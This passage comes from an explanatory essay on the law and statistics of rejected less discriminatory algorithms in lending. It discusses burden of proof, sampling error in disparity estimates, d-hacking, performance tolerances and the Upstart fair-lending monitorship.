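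It is hard to say what the lender knew. It had an estimate from past applicants, and even an honest search can pass over the model that later proves fairest. It also knew that B would approve more defaulters and refuse more good borrowers in group 1. So the lender could have known about B without knowing that it was wrong to reject it. But given the report, the lender can no longer say that it had no idea a smaller disparity was possible. It seems fair to ask such a lender for its reasons by shifting the burden to it.

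If firms were liable only for rejecting less discriminatory models they knew about, they would do best not to look for any. Black and colleagues avoid this result because a lender that made no reasonable search would fail to justify its model anyway. Scherer and colleagues leave deliberate ignorance to disparate treatment law, which requires proof of intent. A worker would have little evidence of intent if the firm had no records of alternative models.

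The argument from knowledge is the only one here that bears on the two most severe rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far the creditor's violation was intentional. But two rows of test results would not be enough to show intent. An email saying that A was preferable because it approved fewer people in group 2 would be strong evidence. Without something like it, the results are consistent with a lender that cared about defaults, or that gave no thought to the disparity. Such carelessness may deserve a remedy even though it is not a discriminatory purpose.

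### How necessary was model A?

The defence of business necessity is harder to make when an equally good model was available. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) say in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a shorter version of the same article, that it makes little sense to call a model necessary if the firm could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate one with less disparate effect. A lender with B in its files had already found such a model. They also argue that courts should ask what steps the defendant took to find an alternative, not whether the plaintiff can offer one.

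Some courts have reasoned this way about ordinary workplace rules. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a pizza company banned its delivery drivers from wearing beards. The ban disproportionately excluded Black men, who are more likely to have a skin condition that makes shaving difficult or impossible. The Eighth Circuit required the company to prove that it had a compelling need for the ban and no effective alternative, and found that the company could easily have made a medical exception. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), about a strength test for new workers, the same court rejected the employer's argument that the burden of proof on alternatives fell entirely on the other side.

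This reasoning is harder to apply to a rejected model under the text of Title VII, which requires the worker to demonstrate an alternative that the employer "refuses to adopt". Black and colleagues say their approach leaves this step intact, because workers could still use it for alternatives the employer had overlooked. But an employer cannot overlook a model it built and tested. A rejected model is close to the clearest example of a refused alternative, and the statute makes the worker prove it. Shifting the burden to the employer for rejected models is therefore harder to reconcile with Title VII than imposing a general duty to search. The housing and credit statutes contain no such clause, so courts have more freedom there.

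A firm that rejected a less discriminatory model needs only to explain its choice between two models it had already compared. A common objection to putting the burden of proof on firms, that they would have to prove no better alternative exists, therefore has little force in such cases. HUD gave that objection as a reason for placing the burden on plaintiffs in its 2013 housing rule.

A more serious problem is deciding which models count as equal. King and Mrkonich (2016), in *"Big Data" and the Risk of Employment Discrimination*, expected large datasets to produce "a host of near-optimal alternatives", with slightly different accuracy and effects on protected groups. Courts would then have to decide whether a marginal gain in prediction justifies a larger disparity, if the law permits that trade-off at all. Black and colleagues cite one regulator's answer, a 2021 bulletin in which the Federal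 Housing Finance Agency considered a mortgage model containing a factor that greatly reduced approvals of Black borrowers but only marginally improved the prediction of risk. The agency said that continuing to use the factor would be a violation, because the same model without it was a less discriminatory alternative.

Other definitions are stricter. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on statistical tests for less discriminatory algorithms, requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group, at least as fair, and strictly better on at least one of these measures. B fails that definition because it makes 150 mistakes in group 1, where A makes 140, even though the two models make the same number of mistakes overall.

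So whether the lender needed A depends on a comparison the two sides can reasonably dispute. The necessity argument supports using the report as evidence and, where the statute allows, making the lender defend its choice. It does not support automatic liability, which would prevent the lender from contesting whether the models were equal. It also does not justify a finding of intent or higher damages, because a firm can sincerely but wrongly believe it needs a model.

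### Who has the files

A rejected applicant usually knows only that the lender turned her down. Black and colleagues point out that to build an alternative model, she would need the lender's model and training data, its goals and performance measures, and a record of its choices. She would then have to pay for expertise and computing time. The lender already has most of this and compares candidate models as part of its ordinary work. They argue that requiring her to repeat that work would test her resources rather than the lender's conduct.

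Selmi (2021), in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law*, is more confident in existing law. He argues that disparate impact doctrine is adequate for judging algorithms, partly because many of them are not the "black boxes" that critics describe. Transparency may help an applicant learn how the deployed model A works, but she cannot learn about a rejected model B by inspecting A, however transparent it is.

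Once the applicant has obtained the report on B, however, much of this argument no longer applies. She does not have to build an alternative, because the lender has already built one. But she still does not know why the lender rejected it. Perhaps B performed badly on recent applicants, or relied on data that the lender was about to lose. The lender can explain its reason far more easily than she can guess it.

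Her disadvantage justifies making the lender produce its explanation, but it is a weaker reason for making the lender persuade the court. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court required employers only to produce evidence of business necessity, not to persuade the court of it, but Congress later reversed that rule. The difference would matter most when records are poor. Black and colleagues acknowledge that developers may never have documented their reasons for many choices. If the engineer who chose A has left the firm and kept no notes, a lender that has to persuade the court will probably lose, even if the choice was sound.

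In statistical testing, the default favours the firm. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* starts from the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists and rejects it only if the data are strong enough. A court that worked this way would resolve doubt in the lender's favour. Unequal access to the evidence is a reason to shift the burden of proof to the firm, but only on the points where access is unequal. It doesn't support any harsher rule, because a firm does nothing wrong merely by having its own files.

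### A record made before the dispute

The report on B is also better evidence than a model built for trial. Laufer and colleagues point out that a plaintiff can almost always produce a model that appears to beat the firm's on existing data. The court must then judge whether the improvement would hold on new data, and they say this question has no conclusive answer when the two models are of different types, such as a simple regression and a large neural network.

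The lender's report avoids many of these difficulties. The lender tested B on held-out data before it knew who would sue. If A and B are models of the same type, Laufer and colleagues would accept a direct comparison of the two models' results on representative data. The lender also took B seriously enough to test it, so B is harder to dismiss later as hypothetical.

A rejected model's advantage as evidence over a model built for trial shrinks as the number of candidates the lender tested grows. If the lender tested a hundred, the applicant's expert can look through them all and present whichever appears best in light of what has happened since. Each candidate's report is an honest record, but the expert chooses among them after the dispute has arisen, which brings back some of the problem with a model built for trial. A court could reduce this problem by asking how each candidate ranked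 on the lender's figures at the time. The lender's records can also mislead in its favour, because it decided what to measure and may never have recorded disparities.

This argument is about the quality of the evidence, so it supports admitting the report and giving it considerable weight. It is not a reason to change who has to prove what, and good evidence that a better model existed doesn't show why the lender rejected it.

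### Searching for show

The last argument is that if rejecting a suitable model had no consequences, firms could search for less discriminatory models without intending to use them. A lender could test fifty models, file the results, deploy the one it had always intended to use and present the file as proof of its diligence. Black and colleagues try to prevent this by describing a duty to implement less discriminatory models as well as search for them.

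Some consequence is needed, then, but it does not have to be severe. If the burden of proof shifts to the lender, a lender that rejected B and cannot give a convincing reason loses the case, which already deters lenders from searching just for show. Automatic liability would also penalise lenders that have a convincing reason, and those lenders are not searching for show. It might also discourage firms from searching at all.

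A lender can more easily stage a search by varying only settings that it expects to have no effect on the disparity. Rules about rejected models would miss this, because the lender would have no fairer model to reject. An applicant could expose such a search only by challenging its quality, as the woman in the imaginary lawsuit does when she names the cheap steps that the lender skipped. If courts examined only what a firm rejected, this lender would look better than one that searched properly, found B and had to explain why it did not use it.

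## Can a good-faith search reject the model that turns out fairest?

A good-faith search can reject the model that turns out fairest, and with little data it usually will. If a lender trains a hundred versions of its model and deploys the one with the smallest measured disparity, any of the other 99 may have a smaller disparity among next year's applicants. Laufer and colleagues object to penalising firms for rejected models for this reason, and they ran an experiment to see how often it happens.

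### A hundred candidates and one choice

The study measured disparity between men and women in two public datasets. The Adult dataset has 32,561 records of American adults from 1994 census data, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year from marital status, weekly working hours, education and type of employment. German Credit has 1,000 loan records, and the task is to predict creditworthiness from five facts, including credit history and the amount requested.

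Laufer and colleagues split each dataset into three parts. They trained models on one part and used another, the evaluation data, to choose among them. The last part, the test data, stood in for applicants who arrive after the firm has made its choice.

They tried three types of model. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, a logistic regression adds up weighted facts about each applicant, and a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. To get different versions of each model, they retrained it on random resamples of the training data. For the random forest, they also tried changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices during training. They trained 10,000 models for each combination.

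They then imitated a firm's search. They drew up to 100 of the 10,000 models, picked the one with the lowest disparity on the evaluation data, and compared its performance on the test data with the average of the models drawn. They repeated this 2,000 times. They measured a model's utility to the firm as the share of good cases it approves minus a weighted share of the bad cases it approves.

| Dataset and model | Change in disparity (points) | Change in utility (points) | How often the chosen model was also the lowest on test data |
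|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.53* | −1.10 | 73.1% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.70* | −1.89* | 63.9% |
| Adult, random forest, new seed | −0.58* | +1.30* | 29.8% |
| Adult, random forest, resampled | −0.96* | +1.19* | 37.4% |
| German Credit, decision tree | −0.19 | −0.08 | 1.05% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | −1.36 | −0.61 | 1.75% |
| German Credit, random forest, new seed | +0.15 | −0.32 | 0.40% |
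| German Credit, random forest, resampled | −0.61 | +0.34 | 1.25% |

An asterisk marks a change that went in the same direction in at least 95% of the repeats.

On Adult, all four searches reduced disparity on the test data, and the two random forest searches also improved utility. But between 27% and 70% of the searches passed over a model that did better on the test data than the one chosen. On German Credit, nearly all of them did. Picking at random from 100 models would find the one with the lowest test disparity about 1% of the time, or 20 times in 2,000. Picking by measured disparity found it between 8 and 35 times.

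A firm is also more likely to miss the fairest model when it tests more candidates. For the random forest on Adult, average disparity on the test data fell as the number of candidates rose, but the chance of having picked the best candidate fell too. A firm that tests 100 candidates does more for applicants than one that tests two, but it is also more likely to have a rejected model on file that later looks fairer.

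These percentages are a harsh measure of a search, because they count a miss of a hundredth of a point the same as a miss of five points. Accuracy also played no part in the selection, which is why utility fell in some of the searches. Some of the rejected models may have predicted less accurately, and a court would not treat those as less discriminatory models.

### Why the lowest measured disparity misleads

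Held-out data is a sample, so the disparity a firm measures on it is only an estimate. Take model A's 15 points, which come from approving 60% of 1,000 people in group 1 and 45% of 1,000 in group 2. The standard error, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so A's true disparity could plausibly be anywhere from 10.7 to 19.3 points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that such intervals are valid when the groups are large. It criticises the common practice of comparing a single measured disparity with a fixed threshold, because this treats a group of ten people like a group of ten thousand.

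A big dataset does not help much if one group is small. With 100,000 people in group 1 and 500 in group 2, the standard error is still 2.2 points. If a group is very small, it may be impossible to detect any disadvantage statistically. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for a disadvantage to be detectable, even if all of them are refused.

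A lender choosing between two models has an easier task, because it can test both on the same people. If the sample happens to contain unusually strong applicants from group 1, both models will probably approve more of them, and much of the error cancels when the lender subtracts one disparity from the other. Researchers rely on the same effect when they compare language models on a shared set of questions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls it a "free" reduction in variance. The variance of the difference between two sets of results, A and B, is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so the error shrinks as the results move together more closely. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the error can fall to zero if they are perfectly correlated.

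When a lender tests two models on the same people, the sampling error in comparing their approval rates comes from the people on whom the models disagree. In each group, the variance of the difference between the models' approval rates is the share of people on whom they disagree, minus the square of that difference, all divided by the number of people. If the models disagree about 100 of the 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between their disparities is about 1.4 points. If the lender had tested them on separate samples, it would have been about 3.1 points. Using the same people makes the comparison much more precise, but a lender with this much data still can't tell whether a candidate whose measured disparity is one point smaller is really fairer.

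Picking the lowest of many estimates adds another error. Suppose a hundred candidate models all have a true disparity of 15 points, and the difference between any two estimates has a standard error of 1.4 points. Each estimate then has a random error of about one point, and the lowest of the hundred will be, on average, about 2.5 points too low. The lender will deploy that model expecting a disparity of 12.5 points and get 15, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

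Real candidates do differ in their true disparities, so part of a measured advantage should remain among new applicants. If the true disparities and the measurement errors are both normally distributed, with spreads (standard deviations) *s* and *e*, the firm should expect the share that remains to be *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²). That share is half when the two spreads are equal and 90% when *s* is three times *e*.

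This fits the results on the two datasets. Measuring disparity on all 1,000 German Credit records, with equal numbers of men and women and half of each approved, would give a standard error of 3.2 points, and Laufer and colleagues evaluated their models on only some of those records. They attribute their weak results to the small sample and the models' tiny initial disparity. Adult has more than 32 times as many records, so its standard errors would be between five and six times smaller for a similar split. The differences among the Adult models probably have a similar explanation. A single decision tree can change a lot when retrained, while a random forest combines many trees and changes less, so its versions are harder to tell apart.

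### How far to trust the percentages

The test data is a sample, so the model with the lowest disparity on it may not have the lowest disparity among all future applicants. Some of the searches that count as misses may therefore have picked the right model. Laufer and colleagues also split each dataset only once, so the imaginary firm drew different models across the 2,000 repeats, but the people in the test data stayed the same. The asterisks in the table account for chance in which models were drawn but not in which people were in the test data.

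Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), a team including three of the same researchers, removed the first of these problems in a follow-up, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They treated each full dataset as if it were the entire population, so they could calculate every model's true disparity. They gave a hypothetical developer 3,000 records from it, trained 5,000 models and repeated this on 45 fresh samples. The true disparities of retrained models were often spread over about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Some of the differences between candidates are therefore real, and on data like this a firm can gain from measuring them.

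Neither set of results shows what a bank would find. Both experiments used public data and mostly retrained the same kinds of model, whereas a real search may also change which facts about applicants the model uses. Hays and colleagues note that credit developers often have hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and sometimes thousands of facts about each applicant. They expect retrained models to vary less with that much data. More data would also shrink the measurement errors. With 100,000 people in each group, the standard error of A's disparity would be 0.2 points. Since both the real differences between models and the errors would shrink, it isn't clear whether a large bank would find the best candidate more often than the imaginary firm did.

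### Judging the choice with later data

Laufer and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on the experiment. Suppose a firm has two models, *h*₁ and *h*₂, that look about equally accurate and fair on all its data, and it picks *h*₁ arbitrarily. After some use, the data on actual applicants suggests that *h*₂ would have had the smaller disparity. A refused applicant can then propose *h*₂ as a less discriminatory model, although the firm had no way to tell which was fairer when it chose.

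The more models a firm rejects, the more likely it is that one of them will later appear fairer than the deployed model by chance. If 100 models all had the same true disparity, the deployed one would have the lowest measured disparity among next year's applicants only one time in a hundred. The other 99 times, a rejected model would have a lower measured disparity even though it was no fairer.

An expert who can build new models has even more freedom. Laufer and colleagues argue that no clear line separates ordinary models from their extreme rule, which approves exactly the good risks in one dataset and everybody in another. A standard nearest-neighbour model predicts that an applicant will turn out like the most similar person in its records. It is perfectly accurate on its training data, and a large enough neural network can be too. A plaintiff can therefore almost always beat the firm's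 model on existing data, and a court cannot use a numerical test on that data to screen out bad alternatives.

For this reason they define a less discriminatory model by its expected performance on new people. A candidate qualifies if a court can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the deployed model and have a significantly lower disparity. "Significantly" rules out differences too small to matter or to measure. "Reasonably" is vaguer. They suggest, for example, that a court should be suspicious of a very complex model offered to replace a simple one, since complex models are better at memorising old data. But they give no formula, and two experts could project different performance for the same model.

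The definition also leaves open which data the court should use, and Laufer and colleagues think this depends on the court's purpose. The court should use only data from before deployment if it is deciding whether the firm did wrong or trying to discourage future discrimination, because a firm has no other data to test its models on before deploying them. But it should use all the data if it is deciding which model the firm should use from now on, because if *h*₂ has had the smaller disparity so far, it will more likely than not have the smaller disparity in future.

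They do not resolve the problem that a court using later data to find that *h*₂ is a less discriminatory model may hold the firm liable for something it could not have foreseen. Ordering the firm to switch to *h*₂ without awarding damages for past refusals would fit their argument, where the statute allows it.

Later data can still be fair evidence of fault in one situation, when it helps to show that a lender's held-out data was unrepresentative from the start. Suppose a lender tested its models only on customers of its city branches, then offered loans online across the country, and the disparity turned out much larger than it had measured. Laufer and colleagues allow for this kind of challenge. The lender could have noticed its mistake when it chose whom to test the models on.

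### Firms can exploit the noise too

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) worry more about the firm than about the plaintiff. Their term, short for discrimination-hacking, comes from "p-hacking", the practice of analysing data in different ways until something looks statistically significant. A firm d-hacks, deliberately or by accident, when it selects a model because its disparity looks small in one sample, but the small disparity does not carry over to other people.

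Researchers trained four types of model to predict mortgage outcomes in the Boston area, using a software package designed to reduce disparity, and tested each type on ten random splits of the data. Logistic regression had by far the highest average gender disparity, at 20.1 points against roughly 9 to 11 for the other three. On its luckiest split, though, its disparity was 6.7 points, the lowest of the four. On the German Credit dataset, it again had the highest average disparity, at 9.2 points, but only 0.8 on its luckiest split. A firm that ran all ten tests and reported only the luckiest could therefore make the least fair type of model look like the fairest.

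A lender could use this trick to hide a rejected model's advantage. If it reported A's disparity from a lucky split and B's from an unlucky one, the two might look equally fair. The records that protect an honest firm are therefore only as reliable as its measurements. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend testing on several splits, reporting confidence intervals, committing to a testing plan in advance and recording every analysis. Recording every analysis would also produce a complete file of rejected models, so penalising firms for having such a file would discourage a practice recommended to prevent d-hacking.

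Another experiment used mortgage models trained and tested on applicants from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied to a more rural part of the region. In Suffolk County, a random forest had a disparity of 1.0 point and a support vector machine, another common type of model, had 1.1. Any honest firm might have picked the random forest. But in the rural area, the random forest had a disparity of 5.9 points and the support vector machine had 2.7.

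The two models that had looked clearly worse in Suffolk County stayed worse, but the ranking of models didn't hold everywhere. When the same researchers trained models to predict income in California and applied them in Tennessee, a decision tree went from 7.8 points to 10.2, and a support vector machine went from 3.3 to 11.5. The gap between them went from 4.6 points in favour of one model to 1.3 points in favour of the other. A standard error doesn't capture this kind of change, because it measures only the error from drawing a limited sample from a population that stays the same.

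Black, Gillis and Hall think legal concern about unreliable statistics has focused mainly on plaintiffs' use of them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court described the first step of a disparate impact case as requiring a significant statistical disparity, although it has never fixed how many standard deviations are enough. Black, Gillis and Hall would hold a firm to a comparable standard when it presents its model as fair. It would be consistent to hold an applicant to that standard when she presents a rejected model as fairer, particularly if her expert picked it from a hundred models.

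### Which rejections the objection excuses

The firm in Laufer and colleagues' experiment always deploys the candidate that looks fairest. Some real lenders work this way. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of people who work on fair lending, describes firms that build thousands of candidates and select the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. If one of its rejected models later turns out fairer, such a firm has a strong defence, because it chose the best candidate on the evidence it had and a penalty would punish it for bad luck.

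The firm can also defend itself if it did not find the fairest model available. Black and colleagues accept that the least discriminatory model is hard to find, and argue only that a firm that makes some effort can almost certainly find one less discriminatory than the model it started with. The searches on Adult did that on average, including the random forest searches that missed the best candidate most of the time.

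The lender that rejected model B, by contrast, had measured B's disparity at 8 points and A's at 15, on the same people, before it chose. We can use the models' error counts to check whether this 7-point gap was noise. Two models can disagree about an applicant only if exactly one of them is wrong. In group 1, A makes 140 mistakes and B makes 150, so they can disagree about at most 290 people. In group 2, A makes 160 and B makes 150, so they can disagree about at most 310. Even if they disagree that often, the standard error of the gap is about 2.4 points, and the gap is nearly three times as large. If they disagree about only 100 people in each group, the gap is five times the standard error.

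B was the lowest of a hundred candidates, so regression to the mean would explain about 2.5 points of its 7-point advantage over a typical candidate, or 4.3 points in the worst case. The lender should have expected that advantage to shrink among new applicants, but had no statistical reason to expect it to disappear.

The lender could rightly say that A and B might not be equally accurate, because accuracy is an estimate too. With 2,000 people and 200 disagreements, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points, so B could be a point worse than A, or a point better. But a lender would be applying two standards if it dismissed measured disparities as unreliable and then rejected a fairer model over a tiny difference in accuracy that could also be noise. *The Fair Lending Model* quotes one participant whose colleagues would argue that a difference of .000001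 in AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks applicants by risk, was meaningful. Few lenders could have enough data to measure such a difference.

If one candidate shows a disparity of 9 points and another 10, the lender's data may not show which is fairer, so choosing the second is weak evidence of bad faith. The first is still more likely to be fairer, and if the two are equal in every other respect, the lender loses nothing by choosing it. Repeatedly choosing the worse-looking model could be stronger evidence. A lender that paid no attention to disparity would pick the worse-looking of two equally accurate models about half the time, but would do so ten times in a row only about once in a thousand.

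Many rejected models have no recorded disparity. Participants in the same interviews described lenders that withheld demographic data, and sometimes disparity test results, from their model developers. Those developers rejected models for reasons such as accuracy, without knowing how the models would have affected different groups. An expert could calculate a rejected model's disparity years later, but that wouldn't show what the lender knew when it rejected the model. The experiment doesn't help to judge such a lender either, because its imaginary firm always measured disparity before choosing. If the lender is at fault, it is for failing to measure disparity, and that depends on whether it had a duty to search.

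Other lenders know they have a fairer model and reject it anyway. One interviewee said company policy allowed an executive to decide that a less discriminatory model was "not worth the cost" and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Sampling error and hindsight play no part in that decision. The executive may have a good reason, such as a planned move into a new state where the test results might not hold, but the lender would have to use that reason to defend the decision.

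## When does a firm have a good reason to reject the fairer model?

The executive who decides that a fairer model is "not worth the cost" may be right. A model with a smaller disparity can predict less accurately, cost more to run, deteriorate sooner or be harder to explain, and adopting it might prompt a discrimination claim from people disadvantaged by the switch. Any of these reasons could justify rejecting the fairer model, but a firm can also easily assert them after the fact. Whether a court should believe the firm depends on how well the fairer model had to perform and what evidence the firm had when it chose.

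### "Equally effective" or "comparably effective"

Courts have used two main standards for how well an alternative model must perform. If it must be "equally effective", a lender can reject any model that predicts measurably worse than the one it prefers. If "comparably effective" is enough, the lender must accept a small loss in predictive accuracy.

In employment, the stricter phrase comes from *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), where Justice O'Connor wrote that cost and other burdens help to determine whether an alternative would be "equally as effective" as the employer's practice. Only three other justices joined that part of her opinion, but a majority adopted it in *Wards Cove* a year later. Black and colleagues argue that Congress rejected the phrase when it overturned *Wards Cove* in 1991, and that an alternative therefore needs only to be comparable. This reading is reasonable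 but not certain, because Congress told courts to apply the law as it stood before *Wards Cove*, when the Supreme Court had not yet settled the question. Lower courts have since used both phrases. The Justice Department took the strict view in its 2026 opinion on Title VII.

In 2013, HUD decided not to require that a less discriminatory alternative in housing be "equally effective", reasoning that many housing practices are hard to quantify. In 2020 it tried to require an equally effective alternative without "materially greater costs", but a court blocked the change and HUD later restored the 2013 version. The Ninth Circuit still used the stricter phrase "equally effective" in a 2021 housing case. In credit, federal examination procedures have used both "equally effective" and "approximately equally effective".

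The wording may matter less than it seems, since none of the phrases specifies how many extra mistakes a lender must accept. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's report on an online lender, notes that some courts switch between the phrases within a single decision, and that one court read "equally effective" to mean equivalent rather than identical.

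### Half a point or a quarter

Suppose model B were 84.6% accurate instead of 85%, while model A stayed at 85%. B would then make 308 mistakes on the 2,000 past applicants, eight more than A. If the performance tolerance is half a percentage point, which allows ten extra mistakes, B counts as equally good and the lender needs some other reason to reject it. If the tolerance is a quarter of a point, which allows five, B is not accurate enough and the lender needs no other reason. The models and the disparities are the same in both cases.

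A lender that picks its tolerance after seeing the results can therefore reach whichever answer it wants. Black and colleagues would make the firm justify both the tolerance and its definition of performance. One way to check a tolerance is to compare it with the loss of performance the firm accepts elsewhere. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders keep using a model until a standard measure of its accuracy has fallen by 5% on newer data, and apply the same 5% limit when they consider a fairer alternative. A lender that accepts declines of up to 5% in its current model has little basis for rejecting a model that reduces disparity over a 1% decline.

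The other obvious approach is to treat two models as equal unless the data show a difference too large to be chance. King and Wang object in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative* that the answer then depends on the size of the firm. If A and B disagree about a tenth of applicants, a gap of 0.4 points is well within chance on 2,000 people but nearly six standard errors on 200,000. A large lender could therefore reject B while a small one would have to treat it as equal, even though B makes the same share of extra mistakes for both. A better tolerance would be a fixed amount that matters to the business, with statistics used only to judge whether the true difference is likely to exceed it.

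### What the mistakes cost

A count of mistakes also leaves out how much each one costs. In the original example, both models are 85% accurate, but B approves 15 more people who would default than A does, and 15 more who would repay. Suppose each defaulter costs the lender $5,000 and each good borrower earns it $1,000. The lender then makes $300,000 on the 2,000 applicants with A and $240,000 with B, so it could fairly say that B does not serve its purpose equally well.

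Black and colleagues accept that lenders may define performance more narrowly, for instance by requiring the same accuracy and the same rate of approved defaulters. They expect many models to meet this definition too, though fewer than before. So a lender that cites extra defaults as its reason for rejecting B should be able to show that it looked for a version without them, perhaps by raising the score an applicant needs. Black and colleagues are warier of a lender that relies on net revenue alone, since a loosely specified profit forecast can be used to reject almost any model.

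Courts have not agreed on how much expense a defendant must bear to adopt a fairer practice. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), which King and Wang discuss, Black and Hispanic applicants to a fire department proposed returning to the hiring procedure the county had used under an earlier court decree. The fire chief testified that the recruits hired that way had been just as competent. The applicants still lost, partly because the county's new procedure was more cost-efficient, which the Ninth Circuit considered a legitimate need. By contrast, the Fourth Circuit held in *Lorillard* that avoiding the expense of changing a practice does not justify discrimination. The EEOC took a middle position in a 1971 decision, saying that the expense an employer should bear rises with the size of the disparate impact.

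In lending, regulators have sometimes expected firms to give up revenue. The CFPB took action in 2015 and 2016 against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, which let car dealers mark up customers' interest rates. In each case it identified three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced income from the markups. Both cases ended in settlements rather than court rulings, and the CFPB has since abandoned the legal theory behind them.

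The cost also depends on when the lender chooses. A lender that already uses A would have to test, approve and install B, and may have to retrain staff. A lender choosing between two unused candidates has to do most of this for either one, so it can count only the difference in running costs. Invoices for extra data or an estimate of computing time would be good evidence of that difference if they predate the decision.

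### Upstart and its monitor

The best public record of a dispute over these questions concerns Upstart, an online lending platform. Its machine learning model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, and the banks and investors that fund the loans rely on those predictions. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's use of education data led to higher prices for people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the finding. That December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, the monitor would look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model’s predictiveness", but the two sides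 never agreed on what that meant.

The monitor measured disparity with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. Model A's ratio would be 45% divided by 60%, or 0.75, and model B's would be 0.86. Using applications from early 2021, Relman Colfax found that Upstart's ratio for Black applicants relative to white applicants was below 0.90, the level at which the monitor would look for alternatives. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Later data gave the same result for Black applicants. The public reports omit the exact ratios to protect Upstart's confidential information. Upstart called such disparities an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

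The monitor searched for alternatives by retraining Upstart's model many times, leaving out some of the facts it already used and adjusting the settings that control how it learns. It recorded the error and disparities for each version. The search was limited because the monitor did not collect new data or change what the model predicted.

The monitor then had to decide how much extra error to allow. Upstart tests a model by dividing its past loans into several parts, training on all but one, and measuring the error on the part left out. It repeats this for each part, and the error varies from part to part. The monitor calculated that the average error on five parts had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's own scale, so a new test would have about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the average and a 95% chance of falling within 20. It called this range the "uncertainty interval"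 and used the narrower, 10-point version as its tolerance. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted performance anywhere in that range when it deployed its model, and so could not easily claim that an alternative in the same range failed to meet its needs.

Most of the candidates either added too much error or did not reduce the disparity. Relman Colfax focused on two that did better, Model 2 and Model 4.

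| Compared with Upstart's own model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra error (points) | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Within the 10-point tolerance? | Yes | No |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 2 was as good as Upstart's model at identifying borrowers who would default, so its extra error may have come mainly from predicting early repayment. The profit figures probably overstate the harm. To calculate them, the monitor had to assume that Upstart's existing model was exactly right about every borrower, which makes any other model look worse. The monitor also had evidence that all three models predicted too many defaults. Upstart itself would have earned more from either alternative, because it collects a fee for each loan. The banks and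 investors would have borne any loss, and might then have taken their money elsewhere.

The monitor concluded that a court would probably accept Model 2 as a less discriminatory alternative. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, which made Model 2 obsolete. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart use the same method on future versions and adopt any fairer alternative that fell within the uncertainty interval and met its other conditions.

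Upstart refused to use the interval. It argued that the method was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. It also said that, unlike an ordinary bank, its business is selling the most accurate predictions it can to lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report, records that the two sides ended at an impasse. Strictly speaking, Upstart rejected a rule for deciding which models to adopt, although Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* describes it as having rejected an alternative model.

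### Who was right about the tolerance?

Upstart had the better statistical method. It compares two models on the same loans, which removes much of the sampling error from the difference between them. The monitor's interval measures how much a single model's error varies from sample to sample, so Model 2 could be reliably worse than Upstart's model and still fall well inside that interval.

The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still too small to matter in practice. That is true, but the interval doesn't show that this difference is too small to matter. A shop owner whose weekly takings vary by $1,000 may still be unwilling to lose $500 every week. Upstart also generally updates its model when a new version is better by a statistically reliable margin, and usually requires a gain of at least one point to cover the cost of the update. By the monitor's own test of consistency,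 Upstart can therefore plausibly object to losing 4.8 points.

The interval also shrinks as the number of test results increases. Upstart usually uses at least 15 results rather than five. Using 15 would have reduced the tolerance from 10 points to about 5, although the monitor thought 5 was too narrow because the results were not independent. Model 2 would have narrowly passed either way.

The monitor had stronger evidence from a test on later loans. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on borrowers from before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on held-out loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. When the monitor divided those later loans into five parts, the alternative did better on two of them. If that pattern were general, a lender could infer little about its losses in use from a small loss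 in testing. The monitor acknowledged a weakness in the test. It had used data up to 2021 to choose which facts to leave out of the alternative, so the alternative had benefited indirectly from the loans on which it was later tested.

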